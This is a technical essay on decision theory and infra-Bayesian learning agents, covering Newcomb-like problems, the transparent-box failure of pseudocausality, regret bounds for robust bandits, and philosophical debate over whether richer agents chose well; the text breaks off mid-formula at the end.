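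| Agent's policy | Forecast policy | What survives | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Pay | Everything | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099 |
| Pay | Refuse | The 99% with no letter and no termites | 0.99 × 0 = 0 |
| Refuse | Pay | The 1% with no letter and termites | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 |
| Refuse | Refuse | Everything | 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01 |

In the second row, the blackmailer expects a refusal. If there are termites, the agent receives the letter and pays, which contradicts the forecast, so the 1 per cent on that branch disappears. In the third row, the blackmailer expects payment but the agent refuses, so the 99 per cent on the branch with the letter disappears.

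The highest expected loss is 0.01099 ($10,990) for paying and 0.01 ($10,000) for refusing, so the agent refuses. The house has termites 1 per cent of the time under either policy, but an agent that pays also hands over $1,000 in the other 99 per cent of cases.

AIXI can't easily take one box and also refuse this letter. As in the scandal case, paying prevents the damage in linked programs. Here, paying $1,000 saves $1 million, so AIXI pays if linked programs have more than 0.1 per cent of the weight, which is also its threshold for one-boxing. If they have 1 per cent of the weight in both problems, it takes one box and pays the blackmailer. The quasi-Bayesian hypothesis treats the two cases differently because it includes how each forecast comes about. Omega's forecast determines what is in the box, but the blackmailer's determines only who receives a letter. A quasi-Bayesian prior may also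 include AIXI's linked programs, as hypotheses with a single environment, and the agent pays if these have too much weight.

The same method gives the right policy in counterfactual mugging. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* sets the prize at $10,000 and the payment at $100, so winning the prize has a loss of 0, paying has a loss of 1 and getting nothing has a loss of about 0.990. If the agent pays, the highest expected loss is 0.5, when the forecast is correct. If it refuses, the highest is 0.990. The agent therefore pays, and its answers to the three problems match neither of the older theories:

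| Problem | EDT | CDT | Quasi-Bayesian agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| XOR blackmail | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

FDT and UDT recommend the same three choices as the quasi-Bayesian agent. Those theories have to identify every place where the world contains or predicts the agent's decision procedure, and Kosoy says that no one has rigorously defined how to do this in a way that solves all the standard problems. Her agent needs only a hypothesis about guesses. The match with FDT depends on a condition called pseudocausality, which one version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes violates.

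### Two ways to count missing probability

AIXI's programs that stop on a false forecast closely resemble the fuzzy hypothesis, but AIXI counts missing probability as zero reward, which is the worst possible result when rewards can't be negative. In the fuzzy version, missing probability adds no loss, so it counts as the best possible result.

The two agents also treat the forecast differently. AIXI averages over forecasts, with weight $u$ on "one box" and $v$ on "two boxes", while the quasi-Bayesian agent assumes the worst forecast. Combining each way of treating the forecast with each way of counting missing probability gives four possible rules:

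| | Average over forecasts | Assume the worst forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Missing probability earns nothing | One box if $u > v/1{,}000$ (AIXI) | Both actions have a worst case of 0 |
| Missing probability earns a very large reward | Whichever action Omega less probably forecast | One box (quasi-Bayesian) |

Only the combinations used by AIXI and the quasi-Bayesian agent give sensible results. If missing probability carried no reward and the agent assumed the worst forecast, Murphy would always guess wrong, and the agent would have no reason to prefer either action. If missing probability carried a very large reward and the agent averaged over forecasts, it would try to prove Omega wrong.

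AIXI and the quasi-Bayesian agent can therefore both take one box, for opposite reasons. AIXI gets no reward when the forecast is false, so it compares a million dollars times $u$ with a thousand dollars times $v$. The quasi-Bayesian agent would get so much reward from a false forecast that Murphy avoids false forecasts, and the agent compares a million dollars with a thousand. The quasi-Bayesian choice is more stable because it doesn't depend on which forecast the agent considers more likely or on the zero point of the reward scale. An unconditional bonus of a million dollars can make AIXI switch to two-boxing, but the quasi-Bayesian agent still takes one box, because its worst cases become $2,000,000 for one box and $1,001,000 for two.

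Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, bring AIXI closer to the quasi-Bayesian agent. Researchers have often interpreted AIXI's missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter consider it just as natural to interpret it as complete ignorance about what happens next. The mixture of programs then represents a set of distributions, each of which divides the missing probability differently among the possible continuations.

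Under this reading, they value a policy using the Choquet integral, a method of averaging for probabilities that don't add up to 1. For AIXI's mixture, the result equals the lowest expected value over the set. They prove that this worst case is the same as AIXI's ordinary value if no reward is negative and zero is a possible reward, because the worst way to fill in the missing future is with zero rewards forever, which is worth the same as no future. AIXI can therefore be interpreted as an agent that assumes the worst about whatever its programs don't predict.

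The two readings differ if zero isn't a possible reward. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, a safe action always earns 1. A risky action earns 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 50 per cent chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward in cycle $t$ is multiplied by $2^{-t}$. Always taking the safe action is worth 1. If missing probability means death, always taking the risky action is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe one. If it means ignorance, the agent counts the lowest reward that could follow, which is 1 per cycle. This raises the value of the risky action to 4/3, so the agent chooses it.

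In the fuzzy version of Newcomb's problem, missing probability marks a course of events that the hypothesis rules out, rather than death or ignorance. The agent counts it as the best outcome only so that Murphy never selects that course of events, not out of optimism about what would happen. The agent is pessimistic about which forecast Omega has made.

Wyeth and Hutter say that interpreting missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. They suggest that a better-founded way to rescale the remaining probabilities might exist. Kosoy defends the worst-case rule by what it guarantees to a learning agent. We might want the agent to earn at least a certain amount in the long run (an amount that may vary by environment), to do at least as well as some fixed policy, or to stay within a set distance of the best possible result. According to Kosoy, we can always express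 such a demand as a hypothesis for a worst-case agent. She accepts that we can infer little from such a general framework about how an agent should behave until we know which hypotheses an agent can learn, and how much experience and computing power it needs to learn them.

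## Where does the quasi-Bayesian solution fail?

The quasi-Bayesian solution fails when a false forecast can keep the agent out of the only situation that would prove it false. Murphy can then forecast wrongly without risk, and the hypothesis guarantees the agent far less than the best policy would earn. This happens in one version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Critics also object to the method in cases where it gives the right answer. The proofs that an agent can learn quasi-Bayesian hypotheses cover only limited classes of them.

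In her 2021 AXRP interview, Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes" of this kind, including Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging. The transparent version of Newcomb's problem is an exception.

### A box that is full only for one-boxers

Suppose both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether the large box holds the million before it chooses. Omega puts the million in if it predicts that the agent would take only the large box if it saw the million there. Otherwise, Omega leaves the large box empty. A policy must now specify what the agent does if the large box is full and what it does if the box is empty.

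| On seeing an empty box | On seeing a full box | Earned from Omega | Guaranteed by the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take one | Take both | $0 | $0 |
| Take both | Take one | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The third policy earns $1 million from Omega, but Murphy can limit it to $1,000. Murphy guesses that the agent would take both boxes if it saw the large box full, so the large box is left empty. The agent sees the empty box, takes both and gets $1,000. The guess is false, but the agent never sees a full box, so nothing it does contradicts the guess. The Nirvana trick has no effect here because it rewards the agent only when its action proves a guess wrong.

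The third and fourth policies therefore tie, and the agent could settle on either. Under the third, Omega fills the box every time and the agent earns $1 million a round, while under the fourth, the agent sees an empty box and earns $1,000 a round. The hypothesis guaranteed only $1,000 a round, so an agent can meet Kosoy's standard for learning and still earn that amount forever.

An FDT agent takes only the large box when it sees that the box is full, so it earns the million. CDT agents and AIXI take both boxes whatever they see, so they find the large box empty. The quasi-Bayesian agent can do as well as an FDT agent or as badly as a CDT agent, depending on how it breaks the tie.

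### A box that is empty only for two-boxers

The method works again if Omega's rule changes slightly, so that Omega leaves the large box empty if it forecasts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing the large one empty, and fills it otherwise.

| On seeing an empty box | On seeing a full box | Earned from Omega | Guaranteed by the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
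| Take one | Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The best policy is to take only the large box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. Murphy can show this agent an empty box only by guessing that it would take both. The agent then takes only the large box, which contradicts the guess and earns the unlimited reward. Murphy therefore has to show it a full box, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. It gets this larger prize because it would take only the large box if that box were empty, even though it never sees an empty box.

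In both versions, a false and damaging guess leaves the agent with an empty box. The agent can refute the guess immediately in this version, because the guess is about what the agent does with an empty box. In the earlier version, the guess is about a full box and prevents the agent from seeing one.

### Pseudocausality

Pseudocausality is a condition that separates these two cases. Let $\pi^*$ be an optimal policy for a problem, and let $\pi$ be any other policy. Suppose that an agent following $\pi$, and correctly forecast to do so, would never be seen to act differently from $\pi^*$. The problem satisfies pseudocausality if it has an optimal policy $\pi^*$ for which every such $\pi$ is optimal too. In symbols,

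$$\operatorname{supp}(\nu^{\pi})\subseteq C_{\pi^*}\;\Rightarrow\;\pi\text{ is optimal}$$

where $\operatorname{supp}(\nu^{\pi})$ is the set of histories that have a positive probability when Omega forecasts $\pi$ and the agent follows it, and $C_{\pi^*}$ is the set of histories in which every action agrees with $\pi^*$.

Ordinary Newcomb's problem easily satisfies the condition because the optimal policy takes one box and the other policy visibly takes two. Counterfactual mugging satisfies it because the coin lands heads half the time, and when it does, an agent that refuses to pay differs visibly from one that pays. In the version where the empty box matters, each of the three inferior policies produces an action that the best policy would not.

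The first transparent version violates the condition. One optimal policy, $\pi^*$, is "both if empty, one if full", which earns a million dollars. An agent that follows the policy $\pi$, "both in either case", sees an empty box and takes both boxes, as $\pi^*$ prescribes, but earns only $1,000. The other optimal policy, "one in either case", also fails the test. An agent that follows "one if empty, both if full" sees an empty box and takes only that box, as this optimal policy prescribes, but gets nothing.

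A theorem connects pseudocausality to learning for an agent that meets the same problem repeatedly and discounts later rounds by a factor $\gamma$. If the problem satisfies pseudocausality, then as $\gamma$ approaches 1, the best loss that the quasi-Bayesian hypothesis guarantees approaches the best loss possible in the problem itself, and any family of policies that is optimal for the hypothesis in this limit is also optimal for the problem. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so the agent won't necessarily do badly when pseudocausality fails. In the transparent case, for example, the agent can do well by luck because of the tie.

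The proof of failure assumes that a two-boxer never sees a full box. The remedy relies on the fact that if it saw one even occasionally, its policy would become visible.

### What a little noise changes

Suppose that in the first transparent version, Omega mistakenly fills the box 1 per cent of the time when it forecasts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing a full one. These mistakes earn the good policy ("both if empty, one if full") no extra money, because Omega already fills its box in every round. But they make a false guess risky for Murphy. In 1 per cent of the rounds in which Murphy guesses "both", the agent sees a full box, takes only that box and contradicts the guess.

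The fuzzy version of the theory measures this with losses. On a scale where $1,001,000 is a loss of 0 and $0 is a loss of 1, $1,000,000 is a loss of about 0.001 and $1,000 is a loss of about 0.999. A contradiction removes the probability of the whole history in which it occurs, which also removes the losses from earlier rounds of that history.

Murphy may guess falsely in some rounds and correctly in others. If it guesses falsely in $m$ of $n$ rounds, the history escapes contradiction with probability $0.99^m$. The average loss per round in that history is 0.999 for the $m$ false rounds and 0.001 for the rest, so the expected average loss is

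$$0.99^m\left(0.001+0.998\,\frac{m}{n}\right)$$

Each further false guess adds to the loss in the surviving history but also makes that history 1 per cent less probable. Trying every value of $m$ gives Murphy's best choice:

| Rounds | False guesses in the worst case | Worst-case average loss of the good policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 98 | 0.04 |
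| 10,000 | 89 | 0.004 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.001 |

In the game of 1,000 rounds, if Murphy guessed falsely every time, the history would survive with a probability of only about 0.00004. Murphy does better to stop after about a hundred false guesses, which are a small part of the game. By 100,000 rounds, even one false guess is not worthwhile, so the good policy is guaranteed its million in every round.

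Murphy has no such difficulty with an agent that takes both boxes whatever it sees. Murphy guesses its policy correctly, the box is empty 99 per cent of the time, and the average loss is 0.99 × 0.999, or about 0.989, however many rounds there are. With one round, the good policy has the same worst-case loss, so the two policies still tie. With two or more rounds, the good policy has a lower worst-case loss, but when there are few rounds the difference is so small that other hypotheses in the prior could outweigh it.

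The rarer the mistakes, the longer the worst case takes to improve, and without mistakes it never does. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the worst case falls to 0.37 after 100 rounds, while at one in a million the same drop takes a million rounds.

### How large the reward for a false forecast must be

The fuzzy version needs many rounds because it treats a contradiction only as the best outcome on a limited scale. With a larger reward for false forecasts, a single noisy round can be enough. Suppose that a contradiction pays $R$ dollars. If Murphy guesses falsely against the good policy, the agent expects

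$$0.99\times 1{,}000+0.01\times R$$

Murphy prefers a correct guess when this exceeds $1,000,000, so $R$ must be more than about $99.9 million. If Omega makes one mistake in a million, $R$ has to be about a trillion dollars. An unlimited reward is enough at any positive error rate.

*Belief functions and decision theory*, an early presentation of the theory, makes the reward for a false forecast infinite. Its reason is that if a false forecast earned only the maximum ordinary reward from then on, Murphy could still profit from forecasts about situations that are very improbable or far in the future. The post nevertheless describes the finite reward as mathematically cleaner and easier to connect with learning.

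Even an infinite reward has no effect if the agent has zero chance of receiving it, as in the transparent problem without noise. The post therefore defines a second measure, in which a false forecast can have a nonzero probability smaller than any positive real number. An infinite reward still counts as infinite at that probability, so Murphy avoids the false guess and the good policy is guaranteed its million. This repairs the recommendation by stipulation. The agent's experience is the same under the old and new hypotheses, so an agent that has been finding empty boxes gets no evidence for preferring the new one.

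### Does the hypothesis describe the wrong problem?

One objection is that an unlimited reward for a false forecast changes the problem. Kosoy's main answer is that we should judge the agent by what it earns. If it meets the problem repeatedly and comes to earn as much as an FDT agent, an observer has to concede that it behaves rationally, whatever its internal picture of the world.

This is a strong answer for the ordinary repeated problem, since the million dollars is real and the unlimited reward never has to arrive. It is weaker in a single game, where the agent has no record of earnings and its choice depends on how much weight its prior gave the hypothesis. In the transparent problem without noise, the agent can fail Kosoy's own test, because it may earn $1,000 a round when a million is available. The rich bystander who pays for proof that Omega is wrong makes no difference there, because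 an agent that sees an empty box cannot prove that Omega misjudged what it would do with a full one.

The objection also matters in practice when Omega makes mistakes. Kosoy adds noise to the hypothesis, but the agent may not know the right error rate. A set can cover this uncertainty too. Suppose that, in the ordinary, opaque version, the hypothesis lets Murphy choose any error rate up to 5 per cent. The worst case for one-boxing is then a 5 per cent error rate, which gives $950,000, while the worst case for two-boxing is an error rate of zero, which gives $1,000. The agent therefore takes one box, and no true error rate up to 5 per cent would refute its hypothesis.

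### Why assume the worst?

An agent with a set of possible environments could also average over them, so the worst-case rule needs a defence. Kosoy (2024) introduces the rule in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* through the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. A second holds 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from a given urn has a given colour. People usually value bets on red and black equally within each urn, but value either bet on the second urn less than either bet on the first.

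No single probability can explain this. If red has probability $p$ in the second urn, the two bets on that urn are worth $100p$ and $100(1-p)$ dollars, which add up to 100 dollars, the same as for the first urn. A worst-case agent that puts the chance of red in the second urn between 40 and 60 per cent values each bet on that urn at 40 dollars and each bet on the first at 50 dollars. The rule therefore matches a common human reaction, but that reaction could be a mistake.

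A more direct defence derives the rule from axioms (basic requirements on an agent's preferences). Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, note that natural axioms lead to worst-case choice over a set of distributions, but also that substantial theory supports representing a rational agent's beliefs by ordinary probabilities. Both sides can therefore appeal to axioms, and the disagreement is over which ones to accept.

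Kosoy relies mostly on a third argument, which is that a learning agent will eventually earn at least as much as each true hypothesis guarantees. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that an agent can also meet this standard where it cannot meet the more ambitious one of matching the best action in hindsight. In some families of environments, an agent that attempts the latter falls short by an amount that grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

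The worst-case guarantee is also less pessimistic than its name suggests, because several hypotheses can be true at once. Appel and Kosoy observe that a successful learner earns roughly as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees, or more. Suppose that an agent in repeated Newcomb's problem considers two true hypotheses. The first leaves the contents of the box open and guarantees $1,000. Under the second, the contents match the choice, which guarantees $1,000,000. In the long run, a successful learner must do roughly as well as the second hypothesis guarantees, so its pessimism about the first does not hold it back.

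This argument depends on a long run of choices. It gives little reason to assume the worst in a single choice, where the agent won't benefit from a guarantee about its average earnings. It also shows only that the agent will achieve the best guarantee available. In the transparent problem, an agent that finds an empty box every time still meets that standard.

### A framework that fits almost any goal

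Kosoy's worst-case hypotheses can express nearly any requirement on a learner. With the Nirvana trick, they can also express requirements on the agent's own policy, for example that no change of a certain kind would improve it, or that it should stay within a limit on computing power. Critics can object that a theory that accommodates every requirement gives no specific guidance.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent following the worst-case rule takes one box if the hypothesis includes the Nirvana trick and both boxes if it doesn't, so whoever writes the hypothesis can get either answer.

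Kosoy accepts this drawback and looks for the missing constraints in proofs about what agents can learn, which would show that some demands are impossible to meet. This answers the objection only to the extent that such proofs exist.

### What learners can achieve

The existing proofs mostly concern bandit problems. In each round, the learner chooses one of several actions, called arms, and sees an outcome that determines its reward. In the version Kosoy introduced, each arm has a set of probability distributions over outcomes, and an adversary picks one from the set each round. The learner knows the class of hypotheses in advance but not which one is true.

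Kosoy illustrates this with traffic lights. A city has one road from a residential area to the beach, another from the same area to the cinema, and a third that crosses both. An algorithm sets the lights each day to keep waiting times short. The total number of leisure trips has a stable average, which the algorithm can learn. The split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights, so the hypothesis does not specify it.

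The measure of success is regret. Let $V^*$ be the highest expected reward that any arm guarantees under the true hypothesis. Over $T$ rounds, the regret is

$$R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\,[r_1+r_2+\ldots+r_T]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$. For hypotheses with a suitable linear structure, Kosoy proves that regret grows no faster than about $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero. In repeated Newcomb's problem, suppose the bound were $10\sqrt{T}$ on a scale where the million counts as 1. Over a million rounds, the expected regret would be at most 10,000. Each round of two-boxing costs about 1, so the agent would take both boxes in about 1 per cent of rounds at most.

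Appel and Kosoy extend this beyond linear problems. In their analysis, learning depends on how much reward an agent may have to give up while its observations can't yet distinguish one hypothesis from another. They measure this loss as a function of $\varepsilon$, the size of the differences the agent can't detect. If the loss shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$, and the agent has a good enough method of prediction, its regret grows no faster than $T^c$ for some $c < 1$. If the loss shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$, no algorithm can achieve this.

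The predictions come from an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who reliably profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts conflict with it. An extra, pessimistic bettor profits if the forecasts promise too much reward. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, so no bettor can profit forever and the forecasts can't stay badly wrong. The bound on the total error grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. If the permitted chance of failure is 1 per cent, the bound is about 12 for a thousand hypotheses and 19 for a million. The method also works for infinite classes if a finite number of hypotheses can approximate all the others closely enough.

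Appel and Kosoy's algorithm isn't computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak give an efficient one for a special case, in which the arms and the outcomes each form a ball in ordinary geometric space and every hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the arm to the average outcome. The equations must also avoid a borderline case in which their solutions only just touch the ball. A simpler version of their learner plays one arm for a long block of rounds, averages the outcomes, and checks whether the average lies in its current region of possible averages. If not, it enlarges the region. It then picks the arm with the best worst case over that region. Over a million rounds, it would use 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds each.

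The simpler learner's regret grows as $T^{2/3}$, while the full algorithm's grows as about $\sqrt{T}$ and the algorithm runs in polynomial time. Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, and computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithms. Experiments are at an early stage too. Aryal and colleagues describe their agent as the first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian learner, and it handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no state that carries over between rounds.

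### From bandits to predictors

These theorems don't directly cover hypotheses with Murphy's guess, because both papers require bounded rewards and nonempty sets, which excludes unlimited rewards and contradictions. Repeated Newcomb's problem still fits, because with a perfect Omega the choice determines the reward, so the learner can treat one box and two boxes as two arms. The bandit setting also excludes worlds in which one mistake is permanent, since the learner faces the same arms and sets in every round.

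Other problems fit if each arm is a whole policy for one round, which Appel and Kosoy's framework allows. The transparent problem would then have four arms, one for each row of the table. A learner that tried "both if empty, one if full" would see a full box, earn a million, and soon settle on that arm. This removes the failure of pseudocausality, because the hypothesis connects the outcome directly to the policy instead of relying on an action to expose a false guess.

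The drawback is that the learner has many more options. If a round can present 20 different situations with two actions in each, there are $2^{20}$ policies, or about a million. The learner can't try them all unless the game is very long, so it needs hypotheses about how the results of different policies are related. Someone also has to supply hypotheses in which the world responds to policies, a requirement that Murphy's guess was designed to avoid.

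All of these results assume that the learner's class contains a true hypothesis. This is a weaker condition than the grain of truth that a Bayesian needs, because the hypothesis has to get only some properties of the world right. But the agent has to start with a true hypothesis that is informative enough. Suppose its prior contains only the hypothesis that the opaque box may hold anything from nothing to a million dollars, whatever the agent does. This is true of Omega's boxes. The worst case is an empty box, so the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. After a million rounds it still takes both boxes, even though it has no regret by the formula above.

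## Does ending up richer show that an agent chose well?

An agent that ends up richer in Newcomb's problem has followed a more profitable policy, but this doesn't show that it made the better choice once the boxes were in front of it. Whatever Omega has put in the opaque box, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only that one. Whether ending up richer shows that the agent chose well depends on whether we are judging its act (what it does with these boxes now), its policy (what it would do in every situation) or its design (what its builder decides to make).

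Most people who write about AIXI and quasi-Bayesian agents judge an agent's choices by how much it earns. Everitt and colleagues did so when they concluded that neither CDT nor EDT is the final answer, and Kosoy does so when replying to critics who object that her hypothesis describes the wrong problem. According to *On Functional Decision Theory*, FDT's proponents also judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent.

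### Was the million ever available?

One-boxers usually end up far richer than two-boxers, so they ask them, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz notes that this is the only argument for one-boxing that Ahmed discusses at any length in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*.

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known reply in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), arguing that two-boxers never had a choice about having a million, because there was no million there when they chose. James Joyce, another causal theorist, endorsed this reply and retold the problem in a way that supports it. A rich psychologist stops you on your way to the bank on Monday and offers you $1,000. The previous Friday, he paid $1,000,000 into your account if he predicted that you would refuse the offer, and nothing if he predicted that you would accept. Refusing the $1,000 now won't change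 your balance.

On this view, Omega rewards a disposition it detected earlier, not the choice itself. Lewis says that Omega "pre-rewards" irrationality, to avoid suggesting that the irrational choice causes the reward. *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a dialogue in which Chloe, who takes both boxes, tells the one-boxer Erica that the comparison is unfair because Erica had more money in front of her. At 99 per cent accuracy, one-boxers find an average of $991,000 in the two boxes and leave $1,000 of it behind, while two-boxers find an average of $11,000 and take it all. Chloe eventually decides that the sign of a rational agent is the wealth it creates, not the wealth it ends up with.

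Lewis didn't claim that his reply wins the argument. He asked whether one-boxers must at least admit that a good enough predictor could make irrational people rich, whatever rationality turns out to be. He concluded that they need not. Suppose that Omega convincingly announces that it will leave the million for anyone it expects to make the choice that EDT calls irrational:

- If EDT calls one-boxing irrational, then taking one box is strong evidence of a million, so EDT recommends it.
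- If EDT calls two-boxing irrational, then taking both boxes is strong evidence of a million, so EDT recommends that.
- If EDT is indifferent, Omega never leaves the million. Taking both boxes is then better by $1,000, so EDT isn't indifferent.

Each case contradicts itself, so Omega can't carry out the announcement. An EDT agent can never be sure, when it chooses, that following EDT will cost it a fortune, whereas a CDT agent can be almost sure that agents who reject CDT are getting rich. Lewis therefore called the dispute a standoff, in which each side's view of the riches follows from its own idea of rationality. *Richness and rationality* (2018) also defends the view that the argument from riches doesn't settle whether CDT is adequate.

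### Evidential agents can be poor too

Lewis's result applies only at the moment of choice. Before that, an EDT agent can expect its theory to make it poor. The philosopher Preston Greene shows this with the transparent-box version of the problem. An EDT agent that sees the million takes both boxes, because its choice is no longer evidence about what the large box contains. Omega foresees this and leaves that box empty, as it does for a CDT agent. An agent that would take only the full box finds the million, so the "why aren't you rich?" argument can be made against both EDT and CDT agents.

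An evidential theorist might answer with Lewis's reply, that the EDT agent never had a million to take. Anyone who accepts that reply here has less reason to reject it in the original problem. Greene (2018) concludes in *Success-First Decision Theories* that the wealth of evidential agents doesn't vindicate EDT, because their success does not generalise.

Greene proposes to test decisions the way a pharmacologist tests drugs, by changing one thing, controlling for everything the change doesn't affect, and comparing the average results. He does this in thought experiments, assuming that the agent has accurate beliefs and unlimited computing power. The result depends on what the experiment changes. His three test cases are the two versions of Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, where a medical condition causes both smoking and cancer. The smoking lesion is a counterpart of the kitten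 problem.

| What the experiment changes | Opaque box | Transparent boxes | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act, with the prediction or condition held fixed | Both boxes | Both boxes | Smoke |
| The act, treated as evidence | One box | Both boxes | Abstain, unless self-knowledge removes the evidence |
| The agent's decision theory | One box | One box | Smoke |

The last row is the only one that recommends the more profitable behaviour in all three problems. Greene argues that this row gives a test of rationality. He finds it odd to treat rationality as a further hindrance once all agents have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck. He also rejects the claim that Omega rewards irrationality as such, because Omega rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. In his view, people who judge acts should accept that rational agents sometimes end up worse off.

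He calls a theory that passes this kind of test "success-first", but he doesn't have a finished one. He examines three existing proposals:

- David Gauthier's agent carries out a plan if following it was best at some earlier time. It takes one box if that time is before the prediction and both boxes if it is after, and Gauthier doesn't specify which.
- Edward McClennen's agent keeps the resolutions it has actually made. It takes both boxes if it first hears of Omega after the prediction, as people usually do in Newcomb's problem.
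- Christopher Meacham's agent follows the strategy that it would have chosen with its initial beliefs, before it had any evidence.

Meacham's theory recommends smoking only if it evaluates strategies causally. In Newcomb's problem, the agent then has to ask how likely it is, without any evidence, that Omega has not yet made its prediction. If this probability is $q$, the advantage of a one-boxing strategy is

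$$999{,}000q - 1{,}000(1-q) = 1{,}000{,}000q - 1{,}000$$

The agent takes one box if $q$ is above 0.1 per cent, the same threshold as AIXI's for linked programs. Greene objects that such a probability is vague or impossible to specify, and that it shouldn't matter. He suggests that FDT might avoid the difficulty, since FDT's choice doesn't depend on when the prediction is made.

Greene's table explains the disagreement better than it resolves it. An agent in front of the boxes can still choose its act, but Omega has already examined its decision theory. Someone who thinks rationality concerns only what the agent can still choose will prefer the first row, and Greene's experiments can't show that they are wrong.

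### Fair problems and the anti-Newcomb problem

We can learn about decision theories from how much their users earn only if the test is fair. Suppose a demon kills everyone who uses CDT. Greene compares this to a drug trial in which someone poisons all the patients who receive the drug and nobody else. We can't learn how well the drug works from those deaths.

The usual fairness condition is that a problem's payoffs may depend on what an agent does, or would do, but not on which algorithm it runs. The idea goes back to Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory*, which sets out an early relative of FDT. Greene uses a similar condition. Newcomb's problem satisfies the usual condition because Omega fills the box for any agent it expects to take one box.

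The anti-Newcomb problem, from the online post *Identity and quining in UDT*, shows that a problem can satisfy this condition and still put one theory at a disadvantage. Without examining the player, Omega works out what a UDT agent would do in the player's place, and fills the opaque box if that agent would take one box. To a UDT agent this is the ordinary Newcomb's problem, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. The box is therefore full for every player, and a CDT agent gets $1,001,000 by taking both.

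Omega never checks which algorithm the player runs, and each player's payoff depends only on which boxes it takes. But only a UDT agent has reason to think that the box would have been empty if it had taken both. For every other agent, the million is there whichever boxes it takes. Excluding problems that refer to a particular theory would not be enough, because Omega could run a program that happens to give the same answers as UDT, and it may be hard to tell when a program does this.

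The post also considers what happens if Omega consults the correct decision theory, whatever that is. Call this theory X.

| What X recommends | An X agent gets | A two-boxer using another theory gets |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If theory X recommends taking one box, its followers end up rich, but some other agents end up richer. If it recommends taking both, its followers end up poor, but no other agent does better. The post favours two-boxing here because its author defines the correct theory as the one a rational maker would build into an agent. When X recommends both boxes, the opaque box is empty for every agent, so a maker who knows what X recommends loses nothing by building an agent that follows it. A commenter objects that X should recommend one box because a million dollars is more than a thousand. The author compares agents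 that face the same boxes, while the commenter compares what X's followers would earn under each recommendation.

These two comparisons can also give different answers when nobody predicts anything. One example, from the comments on the post, is a Prisoner's Dilemma against an agent drawn at random from a population that mostly uses UDT. Suppose 99 per cent of the population use UDT and 1 per cent use CDT, and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 as before. The UDT agents cooperate and average 2.97, while the CDT agents defect and average 4.96. The UDT agents still do well to cooperate, even though they end up poorer, because everyone would get 1 if the UDT agents defected too.

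No theory can earn the most in every fair problem. Suppose there are ten boxes, and Omega puts a prize in the one that theory X is least likely to take, or in the lowest-numbered one if there's a tie. An agent that follows X has at most a 10 per cent chance of finding the prize, while another agent that can work out X's probabilities finds it every time. Omega could do the same to any other theory. An agent's failure in one fair problem therefore doesn't by itself show that its theory is defective.

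### Judging an agent's beliefs separately

The computer scientist Lê Nguyên Hoang suggests separating an agent's belief system from the decision system that picks its actions. The belief system uses the laws of probability to estimate the expected reward given each action, including actions the agent may not take. It is never completely certain what the decision system will do, so it can also estimate how likely the agent is to choose badly.

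Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, proves that this estimate is sometimes unavoidably high. Suppose again that there are ten boxes, and that Omega has all the information the belief system has. Omega puts the prize in the lowest-numbered box that the agent has at most a 10 per cent chance of taking, according to the belief system. There is always such a box, since the ten probabilities add up to 100 per cent. The belief system can compute where the prize is, but it gives at least a 90 per cent probability that the agent will take a different box. A better decision system wouldn't help, because the belief system would change its estimate and Omega would move the prize. Hoang concludes that no method of deciding can guarantee the action that is best according to the agent's beliefs.

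He then applies the same separation to Newcomb's problem. In his version, Omega has all the agent's information and more, and starts from the same prior. It forecasts a probability $\omega$ that the agent will take one box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. Let $p$ be the belief system's own probability of one-boxing, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of $\omega$, a measure of how widely the belief system expects Omega's forecast to vary. Hoang derives

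$$P(\text{full}\mid\text{one box}) = p+\frac{\sigma^2}{p} \qquad\qquad P(\text{full}\mid\text{both}) = p-\frac{\sigma^2}{1-p}$$

If the clear box holds $r$ and the opaque box may hold $R$, the belief system prefers one box when

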